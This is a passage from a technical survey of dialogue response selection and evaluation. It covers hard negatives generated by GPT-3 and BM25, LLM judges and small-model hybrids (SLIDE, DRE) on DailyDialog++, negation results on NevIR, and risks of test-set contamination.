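Lee and colleagues' PersonaChat experiment is a stricter test. GPT-3 wrote hard negatives for PersonaChat conversations, still following examples from DailyDialog++, but the adversarial candidates were utterances copied from the context. These are ordinary sentences from the corpus, so a model can't identify them as wrong by their length or style.

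| Source of hard negatives | R_6@1, random test | R_6@1, copied-utterance test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.5% | 31.6% |
| Semi-hard | 81.4% | 33.8% |
| BM25 | 71.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3 | 77.4% | 68.4% |

Training on negatives generated by GPT-3 more than doubled the ranker's score on the copied-utterance test. The score was 4.7 points higher than with BM25 negatives, even though BM25 sometimes returns copied utterances and its negatives are therefore more like the test. The ranker must therefore have learned something about how a response relates to its context.

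A ranker trained on harder negatives could still be learning a simple rule. If many of the negatives repeat words from the context, it can learn that very high overlap is a bad sign. This rule would reject most copied utterances, but also some good replies. The losses on the random test, 4.1 points with negatives from GPT-3 and 9.7 with negatives from BM25, fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues list the loss on random tests as an unsolved limitation.

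### A remedy for negation that the test doesn't reward

Rule-based edits show how much the choice of test can matter. They negate sentences and swap pronouns, much like the negation and subject-object errors in the Korean set. But training with them slightly lowered accuracy on DailyDialog++'s adversarial test, from 77.82% to 77.23%, so they appear useless when judged by that test alone.

But the same edits improved agreement with human ratings. They raised the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the scores, from 0.313 to 0.388, above the 0.371 for human-written negatives. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real systems produce more contradictions and factual inconsistencies than the adversarial test contains. DailyDialog++'s annotators mostly wrote sentences that reuse words from the context to talk about something else, so a model can do well on them without detecting negation.

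The ratings have their own bias, since 1,300 of the 1,500 rated responses came from models that write replies, including versions of GPT-2. A retrieval model selected only 100, and people wrote the other 100. Key-sem, which also uses GPT-2, had the highest correlations, perhaps because its negatives contain the same kinds of mistake as the rated responses. The ratings are only indirect evidence for a retrieval system. A direct test would train a ranker on rule-based edits and score it separately on negation, tense and the other Korean types.

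### Newer language models and the traces they leave

Later evaluators continue to use hard negatives. *PoE* (2022) combines filled-in blanks with simpler damage such as deleted words. *DRE* trains a small model on triplets of a context $c$, a right response $p$ and an adversarial response $a$. With $d$ as the distance between two vectors, part of its loss is

$$\max\big(d(c,p)-d(c,a)+0.5,\;0\big)$$

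This loss is zero once the right response is at least 0.5 closer to the context than the adversarial one. It doesn't use random negatives, so it doesn't directly train the model to reject unrelated responses. On DailyDialog++, the training and test negatives again come from the same annotators.

Recent work on document search gives a clearer warning about machine-written negatives. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to find documents that answer a query. The wrong documents used in training came from a BM25 search, a language model, or both. They scored the retriever with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results and is 100 for a perfect ranking.

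| Wrong documents in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by BM25 | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Written by a language model | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |

When all the wrong documents in training were generated, the retriever learned to find almost nothing. The right documents were real, so the retriever could tell them from the wrong ones by style. That doesn't help when every document in the search is real.

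At the start of mixed training, the generated documents were about as hard to reject as the real ones. By the end, the average probability the retriever gave each generated document had fallen from 0.058 to 0.00004, while the real ones remained hard to reject. Zhang and colleagues also found that the updates from generated documents stayed large but increasingly pointed away from judging relevance.

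The ranker trained on GPT-3's negatives also improved on human-written and copied responses, so it evidently learned more than how to recognize GPT-3's style. Lee and colleagues included five random negatives in every training list, so the ranker couldn't succeed just by rejecting machine-written text.

*Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) also found that generated negatives trained a retriever less well than negatives found by BM25 or chosen by a cross-encoder. The generated negatives' similarity scores to the query and the right document were mostly close to the maximum of 1, so some may have been false negatives. A larger model didn't reliably write better negatives. Those from Phi4-14B often worked better than those from Qwen3-30B, which has about twice as many parameters.

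Zhang and colleagues improved the results by making the errors more specific. Their language model lists what a query requires and how the right document meets each requirement, then writes a version of the document that violates one requirement. They also changed the training loss to spread out the similarity scores of the generated documents so that they are harder to tell from real ones. Together, these changes beat BM25 negatives alone by 1.0 to 3.0 points on the four benchmarks. In a dialogue, the requirements could include the right speaker, the right tense and agreement with what someone has already said, which would produce errors much like those the Korean annotators wrote by hand.

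## Large language models given the same choices

The rankers described so far learned response selection from pairs of contexts and responses. A large language model such as GPT-4 can attempt the task without that training, by following written instructions. In results from 2024, GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the adversarial responses in DailyDialog++, while DEB, the BERT scorer trained on random negatives, rejected 45.6%. But GPT-4 also rejected a fifth of the correct responses. There appear to be no published scores for the strongest models of 2026 on DailyDialog++, MuTual or the Korean set.

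### One response, two, or a numbered list

The simplest prompt covers one candidate at a time. For Dana's wet laptop, it would contain the conversation, one possible reply and a request for a grade from 0 to 4. The system repeats this for each candidate and sends the reply with the highest grade. As with a cross-encoder, the candidates can't influence each other's scores. But candidates often tie, because the grade has only five possible values, far fewer than a cross-encoder's score.

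One way to break ties is to average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the grade it writes. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, the average is 3.9. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 3.6, although the model would most likely write "4" in both cases.

A prompt can instead show two candidates and ask which is better. The answer may depend on which candidate comes first, but asking about each pair in both orders reduces this problem. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so this takes 90 calls.

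With a numbered list, the model can compare all the candidates in one call before choosing. Their order can also affect the score, so a test in this format needs to shuffle them. Suppose a model recognizes the right response 60% of the time and otherwise picks option 1. On a four-candidate test, it would score 100% if the right response always came first, 60% if it never did, and 70% if the order were random. In document search, *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) found that grading documents one at a time or ordering a whole list worked better than comparing pairs on open-domain tasks.

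A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on random negatives, so it has not learned from them that shared words make a response right. It can also be instructed to treat a repeated question or a contradiction as wrong. It may still rely on other shortcuts, and which responses it accepts depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

### GPT-4's errors on DailyDialog++

In *SLIDE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify responses from DailyDialog++ as right or wrong. *DRE*, a follow-up by the same group, repeats those figures and adds Claude 3. The table also includes the group's own small model, trained on the dataset's adversarial responses, and the DEB results of Sai and colleagues.

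| Model | Right responses accepted | Adversarial responses rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3 | 80.8% | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Small model, trained on adversarial responses | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| DEB, trained on random negatives | 87.9% | 45.6% | 66.8% |

The large models make the opposite mistake to DEB. In 88% of its errors, GPT-4 rejected a correct response. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of good replies that a conversation allows. The prompt may also have made the models too strict, and one yes-or-no answer per response is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

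In response selection, rejecting a good reply does harm only if a worse one is chosen instead. Take a pair with one right and one adversarial response. GPT-4 can prefer the adversarial one only if it accepts it, which happens 2.6% of the time, so it prefers the wrong response in at most 2.6% of pairs. Most of its other failures are ties in which it rejects both. If the system broke ties at random, it would choose correctly in

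$$\frac{1+0.804-0.026}{2}=88.9\%$$

of pairs, the same as GPT-4's accuracy. A finer score might resolve many of the ties correctly, so GPT-4 could be better at ranking these responses than its accuracy suggests.

The small model is two points more accurate than GPT-4, but it was trained on wrong responses from the same annotators who wrote the test, so clues such as length may have helped it.

### Adversarial responses written by GPT-4

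For PersonaChat and TopicalChat, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write five correct and five adversarial responses per context. Like the annotators of DailyDialog++, GPT-4 had to write adversarial responses that used words from the context, or related words, but didn't fit the conversation. The related words could be synonyms, antonyms, words that sound alike or words that often occur together. The prompt also included a sample conversation with both kinds of response.

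In one of the resulting items, a speaker discussing *Black Panther* calls it one of the best movies of 2018 and asks for the other person's opinion. The correct response agrees it was a standout film that year. The adversarial response says the person had one of the best pizzas of their life in 2018, at an Italian place downtown.

In *DRE*, a language model checks each pair of responses, and GPT-4 tries again if the check fails. This removes some bad items but also items that are difficult for language models, so the sets may be easier for language models than for other scorers.

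People then examined 1,200 of the responses and found more than 98% appropriate to their contexts. An adversarial response is supposed to be inappropriate, so either this check covered only the right responses or "appropriate" meant that the label was correct. At least one published adversarial response seems a reasonable thing to say next. Two people are trading odd facts, including that music was once an Olympic sport, and the response is "Did you know that many famous musicians started their careers in gospel choirs?"

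Finally, Zhao and colleagues tested a small model trained on DailyDialog++. Its accuracy was 88% on that dataset, 83% on the new PersonaChat set and 85% on the TopicalChat set, so the training on responses written by human annotators mostly carried over to responses written by GPT-4.

### Combining small and large models

Because the small model accepts more of the right responses and the large ones reject more of the wrong ones, Zhao and colleagues combined them. The small model is based on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with 66 million parameters. It measures the distance between context and response, $s_d$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and estimates the probability that the response is right, $s_p$. Its score is

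$$s_c=1-s_d+s_p$$

SLIDE, the first method, uses this score if it is at least 0.5 and otherwise brings in the large model's score. DRE first puts the small model's results in the large model's prompt, along with how accurate the small model and GPT-4 are as classifiers. The large model returns a score for the response and a number, $s_{\mathrm{Inf}}$, for how much the small model influenced it. According to the written description, DRE then multiplies the large model's score by $s_c$ and $s_{\mathrm{Inf}}$, but the last formula in the paper leaves out $s_{\mathrm{Inf}}$.

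Suppose the large model scores an unusual but good reply 2 out of 5, and the influence is 1. If the small model gives a distance of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9, $s_c$ is 1.7 and the final score rises to 3.4. The final score falls to 0.6 for a wrong reply with the same initial score, a distance of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1.

To test the method, three people rated 600 responses from each dataset for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether facts in the context support the response). Native speakers had first revised the responses to sound more human. GPT-4 was not a judge because it had written many of the responses. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each model's scores and the human ratings, for the large model alone and then with DRE.

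| Model | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.448 → 0.744 | 0.606 → 0.729 | 0.643 → 0.742 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.670 → 0.753 | 0.629 → 0.730 | 0.638 → 0.747 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.615 → 0.748 | 0.703 → 0.752 | 0.611 → 0.726 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.635 → 0.699 | 0.609 → 0.616 | 0.642 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.648 → 0.694 | 0.559 → 0.686 | 0.551 → 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.670 → 0.703 | 0.662 → 0.705 | 0.636 → 0.671 |
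| Small model alone | 0.728 | 0.711 | 0.741 |

Every large model agrees better with people when combined with the small model. But on all three datasets, the small model does better alone than in combination with Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. Even the best combination improves on the small model by only 0.006 to 0.041, so the small model accounts for most of the benefit. Unlike the large models, it had been trained on responses produced in the same way as those in the test.

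*DRE* also reports an experiment in which the small model was trained only on DailyDialog++ and then helped judge the other two datasets. The correlations stayed high, but eight of the nine Pearson correlations for TopicalChat match, to three decimals, those from a small model trained on TopicalChat. Two different small models would be very unlikely to produce such similar results, so I wouldn't rely on this experiment.

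In one published case, a large model missed an obvious error. Asked about a weekend trip to Paris, the speaker replies that the Great Wall was breathtaking and the Chinese food delicious. The large model alone gave this reply 4.3 out of 5, almost as much as the 4.5 it gave a reply about the Eiffel Tower. With DRE, the score fell to 1.2. The rating criteria may partly explain the high score, since the reply is natural, well structured and engaging, and is clearly weak only on groundedness.

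*Emphasising Structured Information* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared human ratings with model scores on separate sets with random and adversarial negatives. On DailyDialog++, GPT-4, prompted with a method called G-Eval, had a correlation of 0.432 on the random set and 0.430 on the adversarial set. This fits the finding that GPT-4 is good at rejecting adversarial responses. But DEB's correlation didn't fall either (0.324 and 0.349), so this measure may not be sensitive enough to detect the problem.

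### Scores that are missing

There seem to be no published MuTual scores for prompted models, even older ones. The most recent results appear to be in *PathReasoner* (2024), and they come from models trained on the dataset. *BotChat* (2023) uses MuTual only as a source of human conversations to compare with those of large language models.

Without scores for current models, we can't tell whether they would do well or badly. GPT-4's results from 2024 are a poor guide to how a model from 2026 would do, and DailyDialog++ doesn't separate its responses into negation, tense and the other types used in Korean. A similar breakdown would be possible in English. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes test responses with negated verbs or swapped names, and others that repeat something the same speaker said earlier.

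Newer evidence on how well models follow a conversation comes from tasks other than response selection. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on coding, database, action and mathematics tasks, with the instructions spread over several turns. In some conversations, the user considered a change and then rejected it, so the original task still applied. These rejected changes lowered average accuracy by 8.06 points, compared with 4.43 points for a neutral clarification. Results varied widely between models and tasks, and GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 still scored at least 85% in every multi-turn coding condition.

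### Negation in document search

The clearest comparison of model types on negation comes from search, not dialogue. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) collected 2,556 pairs of documents that are nearly identical except for a negation. According to one document in a pair, cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", while according to the other, it did so throughout both countries. Crowdworkers wrote two queries for each pair, one answered only by the first document and the other only by the second. They could not use words that appear in just one of the documents, so word matching is almost useless.

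A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, which scores 0.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiments and added newer models. They gave language models both documents with identifiers and asked for them in order of relevance.

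| Type | Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Bi-encoder | BERT trained on web search | 6.9% |
| Bi-encoder | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Bi-encoder | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-base | 34.9% |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-3B | 50.6% |
| Cross-encoder | Jina reranker v2 | 65.2% |
| Prompted language model | Mistral-7B | 46.3% |
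| Prompted language model | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Prompted language model | o3-mini | 77.3% |

The largest gains came with stronger language models, but how the candidates are presented to the model isn't decisive. *Rank1* (2025), a family of rerankers that reason before judging a document, also reached 70.1% while scoring one document at a time.

These percentages look lower than they would if each two-way choice were scored separately. GPT-4o ranked both queries correctly in 70.1% of pairs and at most one in each of the others, so its accuracy on individual queries was between 70.1% and 85.1%. Three people got everything right, but they saw only ten pairs, so human performance is less certain than their perfect score suggests.

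Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 70.1% to 76.9% but lowered Mistral's. GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed on a pair that distinguished formal from informal exhibitions when the query asked about an officially organized event. Answering correctly takes some knowledge of the world as well as attention to the negation.

Fine-tuning on NevIR brought the much smaller MonoT5-base to 71.3%, about the same as GPT-4o without examples. But its mean reciprocal rank on ordinary web searches was then only 0.16. The checkpoint that did best on both tasks together scored 71.6% on NevIR and 0.30 on ordinary searches. Van den Elsen and colleagues also tried a second dataset, in which the query itself excludes something, such as "flowers besides tulips". Of the four model types they fine-tuned, only the cross-encoder carried over what it had learned from one dataset to the other.

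*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) used NevIR to show how much ties can matter. Qwen3-14B graded the top 20 search results for each query from 0 to 4, one at a time. For 27% of queries, it gave both documents in a pair the same grade, usually the maximum. The original search order broke these ties correctly only 48.6% of the time. When the grades differed, the model was right 91.9% of the time. Overall, the right document ranked higher for 77.5% of queries, compared with 69.8% for a cross-encoder. But when each model received only the two documents and ties counted as failures, Qwen scored 64.8% and the cross-encoder 70.0%. Counting Qwen's ties as half right would raise its score to 79.0%.

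NevIR uses short information-seeking queries and documents that average over 100 words. A dialogue ranker has to notice that a one-line reply contradicts what someone has just said, and may also have to work out who said it. The NevIR results make it plausible that prompted models would handle the Korean negation errors better than BERT did, but they don't show what score those models would get on that test.

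### When a model may have seen the test

DailyDialog++ and MuTual have been public since 2020 and the Korean set since 2021. A language model trained on text from the web may have read their conversations, candidates and labels. It could then pick the right response because it remembers it. If a model remembers a share $m$ of the answers and would get a share $p$ of the rest right, its score is

$$m+(1-m)p$$

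With $p$ at 70% and $m$ at 20%, the score would be 76%. The score alone doesn't reveal how much comes from memory.

MuTual's test answers are private, but copies of the original listening exams with answer keys may be online. A model could recognize the correct exam answer inside the rewritten response.

This objection applies less to the older models' results on the GPT-4-written responses. GPT-3.5 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024 came out before *SLIDE* appeared in May 2024, so they probably weren't trained on those responses, though they could have been trained on the original conversations. Later models may have been trained on both.

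Rewording the items partly tests for memorization, since a model that relies on memorized sentences should do worse on paraphrases. Bian and colleagues tried this on 24 NevIR queries. Qwen got 23 right in the original wording, 20 with synonyms and 23 with renamed people and places. The additional failures with synonyms were all ties. They take this as a sign that Qwen is sensitive to wording, and say it may have been exposed to NevIR earlier. A stronger test would use new conversations and candidates, written to the same instructions after the model's training ended.
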